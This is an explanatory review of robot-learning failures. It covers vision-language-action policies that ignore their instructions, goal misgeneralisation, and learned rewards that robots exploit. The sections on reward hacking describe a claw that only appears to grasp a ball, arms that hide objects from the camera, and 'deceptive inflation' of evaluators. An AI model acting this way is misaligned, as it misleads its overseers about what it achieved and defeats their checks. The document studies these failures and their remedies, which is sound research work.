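To measure this in simulation, Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF (CF stands for "counterfactual"). Each of its 50 tasks pairs a scene layout from LIBERO, for which the policies have already learned a task, with a different instruction that the robot could carry out there. In fifteen tasks, the target is an object that was only background in training, and in ten it is a different object on the table. Ten more involve longer sequences with new targets, and the last fifteen have targets that never appeared in fine-tuning.

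The benchmark measures whether a robot follows the instruction separately from whether it completes the task. The grounding rate is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the requested object, whatever happens next, and the success rate is the share in which the robot completes the task. Fang and colleagues also compute both rates for the scene's original task. This distinguishes a robot that finds the right object but drops it from one that completes the original task instead.

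The researchers tested the officially released LIBERO versions of three VLAs, and a fourth, X-VLA, that they fine-tuned themselves. The figures are percentages of trials, averaged over the four groups of tasks.

| Policy | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Touched original target | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
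| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 13.8 | 56.1 | 39.3 |

With the original instructions, the first three policies complete between 94% and 97% of LIBERO's tasks.

Fang and colleagues attribute the failures to a "vision shortcut", in which the policy infers the task from the scene alone. Two further tests support this explanation. When they left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1% of the original LIBERO tasks and π0.5 completed 51.7%, though π0 completed only 18.5%. When they removed the original target from the scenes of the 15 tasks with background objects and kept the new instructions, π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. So in many of π0.5's failures, the familiar object's presence stopped it from doing a new task it was able to do.

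### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

Their remedy, counterfactual action guidance, resembles Wu's method of running the policy a second time with the object erased, except that here the second run leaves out the instruction. The robot then exaggerates the difference between the two results:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

Here $a_{\text{with}}$ and $a_{\text{without}}$ are the movements the policy proposes with and without the instruction, and $\omega$ sets the strength. At $\omega=1$ the policy is unchanged.

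Suppose the familiar object is on the right and the requested one is on the left. Without the instruction, the policy outputs a movement of 4 cm right and 3 cm forward. With it, the output is 1 cm right and 3 cm forward, so the instruction shifts the movement 3 cm to the left, but the arm still goes right. With $\omega=1.5$, the sideways movement becomes 4 + 1.5 × (1 − 4) = −0.5, or half a centimetre left, and the forward movement stays at 3 cm. With $\omega=3$, the arm goes 5 cm left, which may be too far. Fang and colleagues found that strong guidance made movements less accurate. They chose $\omega=1.5$ for π0.5 and $\omega=3$ for OpenVLA-OFT, which responds less to language. Like Wu's method, guidance can only amplify a response that the policy already has.

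The movement predicted without the instruction can come from the same policy given a blank instruction, or from a second network trained on the same demonstrations with the instructions removed. On LIBERO-CF, π0.5's success rose from 13.2% to 16.8% with the blank instruction and to 21.7% with the second network. The second network reduced completions of the original task by much more than it raised success, from 60.9% to 36.2%. In many trials, guidance stopped the robot from doing the original task, but the robot still didn't finish the one it was told to do.

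Either option increases the time π0.5 needs to compute 15 movements from 80 to about 130 milliseconds. The second network also increases the memory required from 8.5 to 16.5 gigabytes, and takes about three hours to train for LIBERO on eight H100 processors.

The results on the real arm are better. Fang and colleagues recorded what happened in every trial, including 160 trials of instructions for which π0.5 had seen one demonstration or none. Adding them up gives:

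| Outcome | π0.5 | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the requested task | 61 | 92 |
| Attempted it and failed | 43 | 37 |
| Completed a different task | 47 | 25 |
| Attempted a different task and failed | 7 | 5 |
| No clear target | 2 | 1 |

Guidance did not reduce success on the well-practised tasks (66 successes in 80 trials, against 62 without it). But when Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested the version with a blank instruction on the original LIBERO tasks, it lowered π0.5's success rate from 96.7% to 87.7%.

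### Passing the test without the instruction

A policy can do well on a benchmark of instructed tasks while largely disregarding its instructions. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA with the instruction hidden throughout and tested it on 24 tasks in RoboCasa, a simulator of household scenes. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same design trained with instructions.

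They repeated the comparison on LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

| LIBERO group | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

The Goal group is different because its ten tasks all share one scene. A robot that cannot tell which task its user wants will do the right one about one time in ten, whether it guesses or always does the same thing. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 scored close to this rate on it, 10.0% and 10.2%, when Fang and colleagues blanked out their instructions.

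Lian and colleagues put the point as an inequality. Write $\ell$ for the instruction, $a$ for the action and $v$ for the camera image. Then

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

Given the image, the left side is the information that the instruction and the action share, and the right side is the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. With one task per scene, the right side is zero, so a policy cannot learn to use language from the demonstrations. With ten equally likely tasks in a scene, the right side is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits.

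Training error is also a poor warning sign. On two large datasets of real robot recordings, the model without instructions reached a training error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the model with instructions. But when Lian and colleagues ran them in the SIMPLER simulator, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, while the model with instructions had an average success rate of 55.2%.

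These experiments show that many benchmarks don't require language. But the model without instructions is a separate network trained without them, so its results don't establish that a normally trained policy makes no use of language. The blank-instruction test is more direct evidence on this point because it is run on trained policies.

LangForce is also the name of a repair. During training, it favours actions that the instruction makes more likely than the image alone does, by raising

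$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid v,\ell)}{p(a\mid v)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $p$ is a prediction from the image only. If the image already makes an action 80% likely and the instruction leaves it at 80%, the expression is zero. If the instruction raises it from 20% to 80%, the expression is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The network can't easily compute this for continuous movements, so Lian and colleagues use a stand-in, which is how well the network can predict the words of the instruction from its internal summary of the action.

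Success rose from 47.8% to 52.6% in RoboCasa and from 55.2% to 66.5% in SIMPLER. A real arm picking out one of four vegetables succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, up from 71. Lian and colleagues report only overall success, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right object and how much from handling it better. They recommend recording several tasks in each scene of new datasets, which forces a policy to use the instruction.

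### When "red" means "move down"

A policy can also respond strongly to its instruction and still carry it out wrongly, because it has tied a word to a movement instead of to something in the image. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test in which a robot preparing coffee must take one of two objects, one above the other. Some instructions name a position ("top" or "bottom") and others a colour ("red" or "blue"). In training, each kind of instruction came with its own layout, and the red object was the lower one whenever the instruction named a colour. The test swaps the layouts, but the robot needs no new movement because every object and position had appeared in training.

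| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.6 was right 5% of the time, whereas guessing between the colours would have been right half the time. Scoring that far below chance takes a consistent rule. The model had learned to move down in response to the word "red", and the red object was now on top.

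Being-H0.5 made a different mistake and tended to take the upper object regardless of the instruction. π0.5 often stalled. The paper suggests that the word pushed it down while the image pulled it up, and that the two effects cancelled out, but this is a guess.

*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) plausibly explains how such links form. A robot's movements change throughout a demonstration, but the instruction usually names only the task. The instruction may therefore act as a label for the whole task, and a policy can perform adequately by looking up the movement that goes with each label.

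### Both errors in one model

To tell the two errors apart, Zhang and colleagues ran six VLAs through two tests and recorded where the gripper first closed. That location should differ depending on which rule the robot has learned.

| Learned rule | Same scene, different object requested | Same request, object moved |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the scene | where this scene's usual target stands | the old place |
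| Follow the label | where the requested object stood in training | the old place |
| Find the named object | the requested object | the object's new place |

Moving the object reveals both shortcuts but doesn't show which one a model is using, so the first test is also needed. In that test, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA followed the scene, while π0, π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5 went to the requested object's previous location.

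This seems to contradict Fang and colleagues, who found that π0.5 did whatever task the scene suggested. But in the demonstrations, the scene and the instruction called for the same movement, so π0.5 could have learned to associate that movement with both. Which association it follows probably depends on the instruction. Many LIBERO-CF instructions name an object that was never a target in training, so π0.5 has learned no movement for that name and has only the one it associates with the scene.

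Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) found both patterns in π0.5 in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*. They changed instructions or moved objects in 381 simulated trials, and a person labelled the video of each one. The robot repeated the scene's original task in 52% of trials and did another task from its training in 15%. It did or nearly did what the change required in 27%, and its movements made no sense in only 4%. A second person labelled 117 of the videos and agreed with the first in 91% of them on whether the robot had fallen back on a familiar task.

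Whether π0.5 repeated the original task or switched to another trained task varied with the kind of scene. In LIBERO's long tasks, it repeated the original task in 56 of 72 trials. In the scene that ten tasks share, one set of altered instructions led it to a different trained task in 21 of 30 trials. The scene had not changed, so the new wording must have triggered the switch.

Chen and colleagues also found a fault in the released code of LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO that they and Zhang both used. When the benchmark changed an instruction, the code still gave the policy the old one but scored it on the new task, so a policy that followed its instructions perfectly would have failed. Chen and colleagues corrected this for their own figures, but scores that others obtained on those tasks with the original code need the same correction.

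### Seeing the object and reaching elsewhere

π0.5 can follow the shortcut from words to places even when the network has located the object. Zhang and colleagues moved objects and looked at which parts of the image received attention from the object's name. In π0.5, the attention moved with the object, but the arm still mostly went to the old place.

The instruction can influence π0.5's movements by two routes. The words can mark the named object in the network's processed image, which the part that produces movements then uses. That part can also use the words directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn, in 200 trials with moved objects.

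| Connections blocked | Trials in which the gripper reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Words to image | 0 |
| Words directly to movement | 64 |

So vision was already guiding the arm, but the direct route usually overrode it. Blocking the direct route made almost no difference when the objects were in their usual places (199 of 200 reaches succeeded), because both routes led to the same spot. Neither cut helped π0 reach moved objects, however, and its attention had not followed them. Two robots can therefore make the same mistake even though only one of them has located the object.

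Zhang and colleagues turned the cuts into a form of guidance that strengthens the route through the image and removes the effect of the direct route. On the group of tasks with the largest gain, π0.5 reached the moved object in 52.6% of trials, up from 22.0%, and completed the task in 40.8%, up from 16.6%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%.

Fang's guidance compares having the whole instruction with having none, so it strengthens both routes together, which can backfire. When a tin of alphabet soup was moved, the guidance cut correct reaches from 21 in 50 to 5 in 50. Most of the other reaches ended at the butter, which stood where the soup used to be.

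### What retraining can fix

Task scrubbing, which Gerigk and colleagues used against the camera-angle shortcut, also works on other links between a scene and a task. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the error of the classifier that guesses the task from the visual features, and $w$ sets the strength of the scrubbing. The visual layers receive the signal from this second term with its sign reversed, so they learn to raise the error that the classifier learns to lower.

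Gerigk and colleagues also simulated a two-armed robot that places a cube on a mat to its left or right. In training, the background colour indicated the correct side. With the backgrounds swapped, π0 followed the colour in every trial, so it never succeeded. After scrubbing, it never followed the colour and succeeded in 62% of trials. π0.5 again improved less. After scrubbing, it still followed the colour in 39% of trials, and its success rate with familiar backgrounds fell from 97% to 57%.

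Gerigk and colleagues' tests all involve two tasks, and each instruction has the same target place in training and testing. A policy could therefore pass them by memorising which movement goes with which instruction. Scrubbing pushes a policy to rely on its instruction, which helps if the policy then looks for the named object. But scrubbing could also strengthen the memorised link between instruction and movement, and Gerigk and colleagues didn't test for this.

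Chen and colleagues address that link by adding demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different movement because the scene is different. They do this, for example, by mirroring a simulated scene from left to right, and they train on both versions in the same update. A real arm trained on 400 demonstrations in a single layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials when objects were in positions absent from training. With 400 demonstrations spread over four layouts, it succeeded in 35 of 40.

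However, this repair works only if the difference between the scenes is visible in the camera image. In one group of tasks, Chen and colleagues first mirrored the scenes from front to back. The main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image, so the policy couldn't determine which movement was right, and its success on familiar tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The repair also covers only the distinctions in the new data. Every instruction in one group of tasks mentioned a bowl, and after retraining, the robot still picked up the bowl when asked for something else.

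### Lack of skill or the wrong goal?

π0.5 completes about 97% of the original LIBERO tasks, so a developer who relied on that score would see nothing wrong. An engineer might object that these failures have nothing to do with alignment, and that a robot that takes the wrong cup just isn't very good yet. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes a general version of this objection. It argues that in practice a wrong goal may often bring a loss of capability with it, so the two are hard to distinguish, and that developers are unlikely to deploy a system that fails so visibly. The second claim doesn't hold here, because the failure isn't visible in the LIBERO score.

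Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a robot shows goal misgeneralisation only if it does some other task well and is also capable of the task its user wanted. They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if it would need only a little tuning to do it well, compared with learning it from scratch.

Taking the middle cup when told "left" meets both conditions. The robot went for the wrong cup eight times and lifted it every time. The cups are identical, so lifting the left one needs no new kind of grasp, and the robot lifted the left or right cup in four of the five trials in which it tried. It also needed few demonstrations to improve. Fang and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations for the left and right cups and for two other little-practised tasks. π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of these tasks, 8 with one of each, and 22 with two of each, even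 though the familiar task in each scene had 20 demonstrations. The apple is an even clearer case, because the robot did put the apple on the tray and only had to stop there.

A robot that misses every object isn't substituting a familiar task, because it isn't doing any task well. The same is true of π0.5's stalling in the coffee test and the 4% of Chen's trials with no coherent movement. A robot that goes for the right object but fumbles only lacks skill. For example, when π0.5 was told to put a cup in a basket, it tried in all ten trials and succeeded in two.

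The real arm failed in 99 of 160 trials. In 43 of these it attempted the right task but failed, and in 47 it completed a task that nobody had asked for. In 37 of those 47, the robot did the task it had practised most in that scene, which makes them the best candidates for goal misgeneralisation. The other ten fit less well. In three of them, for instance, the robot picked up a basketball when asked for a Rubik's Cube, although it had practised neither task in that scene.

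In simulation, whether the errors count as goal misgeneralisation depends on the model. GR00T-N1.6's colour errors do, because it had chosen correctly between the upper and lower objects every time the instruction named a position. Many of π0.5's errors on LIBERO-CF probably do too, because it did much better once the familiar object was gone. There isn't enough evidence to say the same of OpenVLA-OFT. It completed the old task in 80.7% of trials with background objects, but it completed only 14.4% of the requested tasks even with the old target removed, so it may not have been capable of the rest. Its behaviour would count under the looser definition used by Langosco and colleagues, which requires only that the agent retains its abilities and pursues something other than the training reward.

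The shortcut of linking an object's name to its usual place is the hardest to classify. In nine of their trials, Chen and colleagues put a different object in the requested object's usual place and then shifted it by 10 cm. The gripper followed the wrong object to its new position all nine times, so the robot was pursuing a target rather than replaying a fixed movement. But when Zhang and colleagues moved an object and left its old place empty, a robot with the same shortcut could only close its gripper on air. By Shah's criterion, the first case is pursuit of the wrong goal and the second is a breakdown, although the robot may have learned the same rule in both, and the same extra demonstrations should help with either.

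## Robots that make the camera image look successful

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained using human comparisons of video clips. Its claw hovered between a ball and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping the ball. Unlike the driving networks and VLAs, which learned a wrong rule from correct demonstrations, this robot did what its reward favoured.

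The trick works because a camera records the direction of each point but not its distance. A point $X$ metres to the side of the camera's axis and $Z$ metres in front of the lens appears in the image at

$$x = f\,\frac{X}{Z}$$

where $f$ is a constant of the lens. An object 2 m away and 20 cm to the right appears at $0.1f$, and so does a hand 1 m away and 10 cm to the right. The two overlap in the image although a metre separates them. The hand would look twice as large as it should, which might give it away, but a hand 10 cm short of the object would look only about 5% too large. It would also hide the place where its fingers ought to be touching the object.

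The hand also overlaps the object in clips of real grasps, so overlap is a reasonable sign of contact until a robot learns to produce it without touching the object. A reward model that predicted the evaluators' choices perfectly would still have rewarded this behaviour because the choices were wrong, and more comparisons from the same viewpoint would not have helped.

The team added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, and OpenAI writes that this addressed the problem. The post reports no controlled comparison with and without the lines. Its animation of the behaviour is good evidence that the failure can happen, but the post doesn't report how often it occurred.

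*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies the general problem of people judging behaviour they can only partly see. It uses the term "deceptive inflation" for a policy that makes people systematically overestimate how well it has done, even without any intention to deceive. In its example, an agent runs commands on a computer and the evaluator sees only a log. If the evaluator thinks hidden errors are unlikely, training favours a policy that hides them. An evaluator who is too suspicious leads the agent to fill the log with detail that nobody wants.

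### A classifier in place of the evaluator

Human judgements are slow to collect, so engineers often automate them. They train a classifier to distinguish pictures of the finished task from other pictures, and use its estimated probability of success as the reward.

*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a robot arm that was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. A classifier's estimated probability of success reached 1.0 although the object was not on the marker. The arm had moved in an unusual way that the classifier's negative examples did not cover.

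Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, found errors closer to the 2017 case. They trained reward models on camera images of a simulated arm, labelled with the true reward. When the task was to stack one cube on another, the arm learned to block the camera's view of all the objects. When the task was to lift a toy banana, the arm dropped it and still received a high reward, because the gripper was out of view. These errors came from the reward model rather than from a person misjudging the scenes. The model had no reliable basis for scoring such images, and it scored them highly.

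To guard against the mistakes of any single reward model, Xu and Denil also trained several and used the lowest of their scores. On a simulated walking task this helped at first, but performance soon got worse because none of the models was reliable in the states the policy had reached.

### Errors that training seeks out

A classifier can have a shortcut, such as a tendency to favour bright images, before any robot trains against it. Engineers can measure errors like this by testing the classifier on new images, provided they vary the right features of the images.

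Optimisation can make a rare error common. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts one in a thousand of the failed positions a robot could reach. A test on 500 random failures would have a 61% chance of missing the error. But a policy that maximises the classifier's score can learn to finish every attempt in one of the wrongly accepted positions, which raises the rate of false successes from 0.1% to 100% with no change in the classifier.

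A classifier's measured accuracy depends on the images used to test it. *GroundedDream* (2026), which trains robots on video generated by a world model, reports that its classifier judged 468 of 500 held-out simulator videos correctly. Its table implies that the classifier labelled 24 of the 224 failures, or 11%, as successes. That rate may not hold for a policy trained on the classifier's reward, because the policy may fail in ways that the test set doesn't include.

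An error can be of both kinds. The evaluators in 2017 presumably mistook overlap in the image for contact from the start, but this habit did little harm until training produced a robot that exploited it.

Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model only on comparisons collected at the beginning, then kept it fixed while using it to train an agent to play Pong. In some runs the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on and on. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes.

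### Retraining the classifier on the robot's own attempts

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, or VICE, automated part of that feedback. A person supplies examples of the finished task, and the computer then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Train the classifier to tell the person's examples from the visited states, with every visited state labelled as a negative.
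3. Train the policy to get a higher reward from the updated classifier.

If the robot finds a position that the classifier mistakes for success, that position becomes a negative example in the next round and its reward falls. VICE resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. The policy corresponds to the first network and the classifier to the second.

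Labelling every visited state as a negative sounds disastrous, since some of them will be real successes. A standard result about GANs shows why it can work. With equal numbers of examples and visited states, an ideal classifier gives a state $s$ the score

$$D(s)=\frac{g(s)}{g(s)+v(s)}$$

where $g(s)$ is how often $s$ occurs among the person's examples and $v(s)$ is how often it occurs among the visited states. A false success that never appears in the examples scores 0, however often the robot visits it. A real success that makes up 20% of the examples and 5% of the visited states scores 0.8. Its score drops to 0.5 once the robot reaches it as often as it occurs in the examples, but that is still far better than 0.

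Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier trained to distinguish success examples from states that a random policy had visited. They used three simulated tasks in which a point had to reach a goal (Maze), a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal (Ant), and an arm had to push a cylinder to a goal (Pusher). Maze and Pusher used camera images, but Ant used only joint angles and coordinates. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over five trials, so lower is better. The last column is for a policy that received a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

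| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

These figures come from policies trained to be at the goal at every moment. Policies that had to reach it only once gave similar results, with one exception. With the fixed classifier, the ant started 3 m from the goal and finished 3.93 from it on average. The difference on Maze is small compared with the spread between trials (±0.29 and ±0.19).

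VICE even beat the true success signal on two of the tasks. That signal is correct but gives a robot no guidance until it reaches the goal region, whereas VICE's classifier can reward partial progress. Some of VICE's advantage over the fixed classifier may therefore come from better guidance rather than from blocking exploits, and the final distances don't show how much each contributed.

### Asking a person about the most promising images

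VICE needed 1,000 examples of success states for Maze and 10,000 for Pusher. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), the research behind Singh's post, reduced this to about 80 images by having the robot ask a person for labels. From time to time, the computer picks an image from the robot's recent experience that the classifier rates as a very likely success, and the person labels it as a success or a failure.

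Labels are most useful for these images. If the image shows a false success, the person's answer corrects the error that the policy is about to exploit. If it shows a real success, the image is added to the positive examples, which partly makes up for the real successes that VICE labels as negatives.

The method worked on a real arm for three tasks. Singh reports that the arm learned to push a mug onto a coaster in slightly over an hour, with 25 queries. Draping a cloth over a box and putting a book into an empty slot on a shelf each took less than four hours and no more than 75 queries. The learned visual reward helped on the cloth task, where a robot rewarded only for the position of its gripper moved in a straight line to the end point and failed to drape the cloth.

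Queries correct the classifier only when a person can tell from the image whether the robot succeeded. Someone labelling a still image of a hand in front of an object could make the same mistake as the evaluators in 2017, and the label would reinforce the classifier's error.

### What the repairs cost

The GAN formula describes an ideal classifier with unlimited data. A real classifier has a limited set of success images and can memorise them. It then rejects everything the robot does, including real successes. Xu and Denil observed this in GAIL, the imitation method that de Haan and colleagues tried on the hopping robot. In GAIL, the reward comes from a classifier that separates expert behaviour from the robot's. As the robot got better at lifting, the classifier kept accepting the expert demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer of those it had not seen.

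The classifier can also separate the two sets of images by an irrelevant difference. If a person photographs the finished task in the morning and the robot practises in the afternoon, the classifier can tell the images apart by the light alone. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) calls this a critical vulnerability of adversarial imitation, because a classifier that relies on such features gives the robot no useful reward. A fix for errors that optimisation finds can therefore create a new passive shortcut.

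Xu and Denil's remedy is to treat the robot's attempts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. If a share $\eta$ of the attempts are successes, then the training penalty that belongs to the failures alone is

$$(1-\eta)\,R_{\text{fail}} = R_{\text{all}} - \eta\,R_{\text{success}}$$

Each $R$ is the average penalty for labelling a group of images as failures, and the expert's demonstrations are used in place of the robot's successes. Suppose half the attempts succeed, and the classifier correctly gives successes a score of 0.9 and failures a score of 0.1. The penalty for labelling every attempt a failure is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$ for each success and $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$ for each failure, an average of 1.20. The correction subtracts half of 2.30 and leaves 0.05, so training no longer pushes the classifier to reject good attempts.

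Xu and Denil applied the same idea to the arm that hid the cubes. A second network learns which images resemble the labelled ones, and the reward drops to zero for images that don't. With this change, the arm learned both lifting and stacking about as well as with the true reward. However, the right value of $\eta$ changes as the robot improves. They kept it fixed and found a good value by trial and error.

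Early in training every attempt fails, so a confident classifier may correctly score them all at zero, and the robot can't tell whether it is getting closer to success. Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021) explains that engineers often smooth the classifier's scores to avoid this, but that smoothing can also mislead the robot. In a maze, a smoothed classifier gave high rewards for positions just across a wall from the goal, and the agent stayed there.

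The post's alternative, MURAL, fits the classifier twice for each image, once with the image labelled a success and once with it labelled a failure, and compares how well the two labels fit. If states were entirely separate, a state visited $n$ times without success would score $1/(n+2)$. An unvisited state would score 0.5 and one with eight failed visits 0.1, which would encourage the robot to explore new states.

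Adversarial training can also be unstable. *REBOOT* (Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues, 2023) used VICE to teach a real four-fingered hand to turn objects into a chosen pose, with 400 success images per task. It found two additions essential for stability: training the classifier on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, and penalising scores that change too abruptly from one image to the next.

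### Real robots since 2024

*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a software package for training real robots that offers three kinds of reward: a hand-written formula, a fixed classifier and VICE. The paper's experiments did not use VICE. They used a hand-written reward to train the robot to insert a circuit-board component, and fixed classifiers to train it to route a cable and move objects between bins. The robot succeeded in all 100 trials of each task.

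So a fixed classifier doesn't always lead to exploitation. The package starts each robot with 20 human demonstrations, which probably matters a good deal, because a policy that begins close to real success is less likely to move into strange positions. Training was also short, at under an hour per policy.

Its successor, HIL-SERL, relies on people to do some of what VICE automates. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) typically trained each classifier on 200 positive and 1,000 negative images, which took about five minutes to collect. They gathered more examples when they found the classifier accepting failures or rejecting successes, and its accuracy was generally above 95%. A person also watched the robot train and took over when it got into trouble. An operator can interrupt a robot that is heading for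 a false success this way, but only while watching it. The robots reached a 100% success rate on every task, including fitting a timing belt and assembling a shelf.

Some researchers still use a separate classifier for each task. *PAKT* (2026) gives a reward of 1 when a classifier using images from the robot's wrist camera puts the probability of success above 85%, and 0 otherwise. Other researchers now use reward models built on large vision-language models. These work across many tasks but can also fail when robots are trained to maximise the rewards they give. In *CriticHack* (2026), such training increased both successes and manipulations of the wrong object.

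Fixed classifiers can also fail without the robot exploiting them. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHIL*, changed the scene twice while a real arm was learning to push candy. The original classifier's agreement with a person's confirmations of success fell to about 46%, on a measure where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that they kept updating recovered to about 96%. The updated classifier supplied the reward, so the original apparently failed because the scene changed, not because the robot was searching for its mistakes.

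The update rule treats an image as a positive example only if a person confirms it, and treats every other image as a weak negative. This stops the classifier from training on its own false successes, but a real success that nobody confirms counts as a failure, as in VICE. Such unconfirmed successes also count as errors in the 46% and 96% figures, which come from a single run. In use, the classifier's confidence must exceed 95% for two consecutive frames before it gives a reward. This filters out momentary mistakes, but not those caused by a robot holding a misleading pose.

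Engineers can at least keep the reward out of the final test, whatever supplies it. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) trains a real arm on a learned reward combined with a person's labels of each attempt as a success or failure. It then tests each policy in 20 blind trials and counts successes from what the arm physically did, so a policy that had only learned to get high scores from the reward model would do badly.

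## A feeding robot trained on preferences that moves the spoon behind the head

People misjudged the claw because a flat image hid the gap between it and the ball, but a learned reward can also go wrong when nothing is hidden and every judgement is correct. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in simulation in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their reward models received numbers instead of camera images, such as joint angles and the position of a spoon relative to a mouth, so the experiments tested reward inference separately from vision. One robot was supposed to feed a person. Its reward model judged nearly 98% of unseen comparisons correctly, but the reward favoured moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

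### Three tasks and a two-part test

In the simplest task, Reacher, an arm with two joints has to move its fingertip to a target. The other two, feeding a person and scratching an itch on their arm, come from Assistive Gym, a simulator for robots that help people. Each task has a "true" reward, which is a formula. Reacher's penalises distance from the target and effort:

$$r = -\lVert \text{fingertip}-\text{target}\rVert - \lVert \text{torques}\rVert^2$$

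The feeding formula also takes account of food that reaches the mouth or the floor and of the force on the person.

To produce comparisons, Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward, then made it act at random 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. They recorded 324 attempts per task and paired each attempt with every other, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They used the formula to label the better attempt in each pair. They then fitted a reward network to these labelled comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model and trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps.

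Tien and colleagues test for reward misidentification in two steps. They first check that the learned reward does well on unseen comparisons, here 1,770 pairs drawn from 60 new attempts. They then use it to score both the new policy and a good policy trained on the true reward. If the new policy does the task badly but gets the higher score, the learned reward is at fault. If the good policy gets the higher score, the learned reward may be fine, and policy training has failed to find the behaviour that it scores highly.

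| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Learned reward: new policy / good policy | Task success: new policy / good policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 45.0 / 3.4 | 0.100 / 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 277.2 / 124.0 | 0.603 / 0.990 |
| Scratching | 0.928 | 16.6 / 10.3 | 0.013 / 0.970 |

Averaged over three runs, the feeding policy still succeeded in 60% of attempts, but its true reward was −27, compared with 129 for the good policy.

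More data did not help every task. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised feeding success from 5.7% to 60.3%, but scratching success never exceeded 1.3%. In Reacher, accuracy on unseen comparisons rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the policy trained on the largest dataset succeeded only 33% of the time, compared with 86% for the good policy. In the second part of the test, however, the learned reward scored the good policy far higher (816 against 191), so Tien and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to policy training rather than to the reward model. HalfCheetah's true reward was probably easy to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives directly as an input.

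### Why the spoon goes past the mouth

The feeding robot's reward model received the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's. Let $x$ be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line from the front of the head to the back, with the mouth at 0. In almost all the training attempts, the spoon approached from the front, where $x$ is negative. The intended reward, ignoring food and effort, is $-\lvert x\rvert$, which is highest at the mouth. A simpler candidate reward is $x$ itself.

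| Spoon position | $-\lvert x\rvert$ | $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front | −30 | −30 |
| 5 cm in front | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind | −10 | +10 |

The two rewards are equal at every position in front of the mouth. As with the cloth rule, neither more data of the same kind nor a held-out test made from similar attempts can distinguish them. But a robot that maximises $x$ gets more reward by continuing past the mouth.

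A few training attempts that overshoot may not correct the error either, because the labels compare whole attempts. Suppose one attempt holds the spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth for 198 moments and 5 cm behind it for 2, while another holds it 30 cm in front for 200 moments. The first attempt totals −1,990 under $-\lvert x\rvert$ and −1,970 under $x$, and the second totals −6,000 under both. Both rewards therefore correctly rank the first attempt higher, by a wide margin. To tell the two rewards apart, the data would need pairs whose ranking depends on what happens behind the head.

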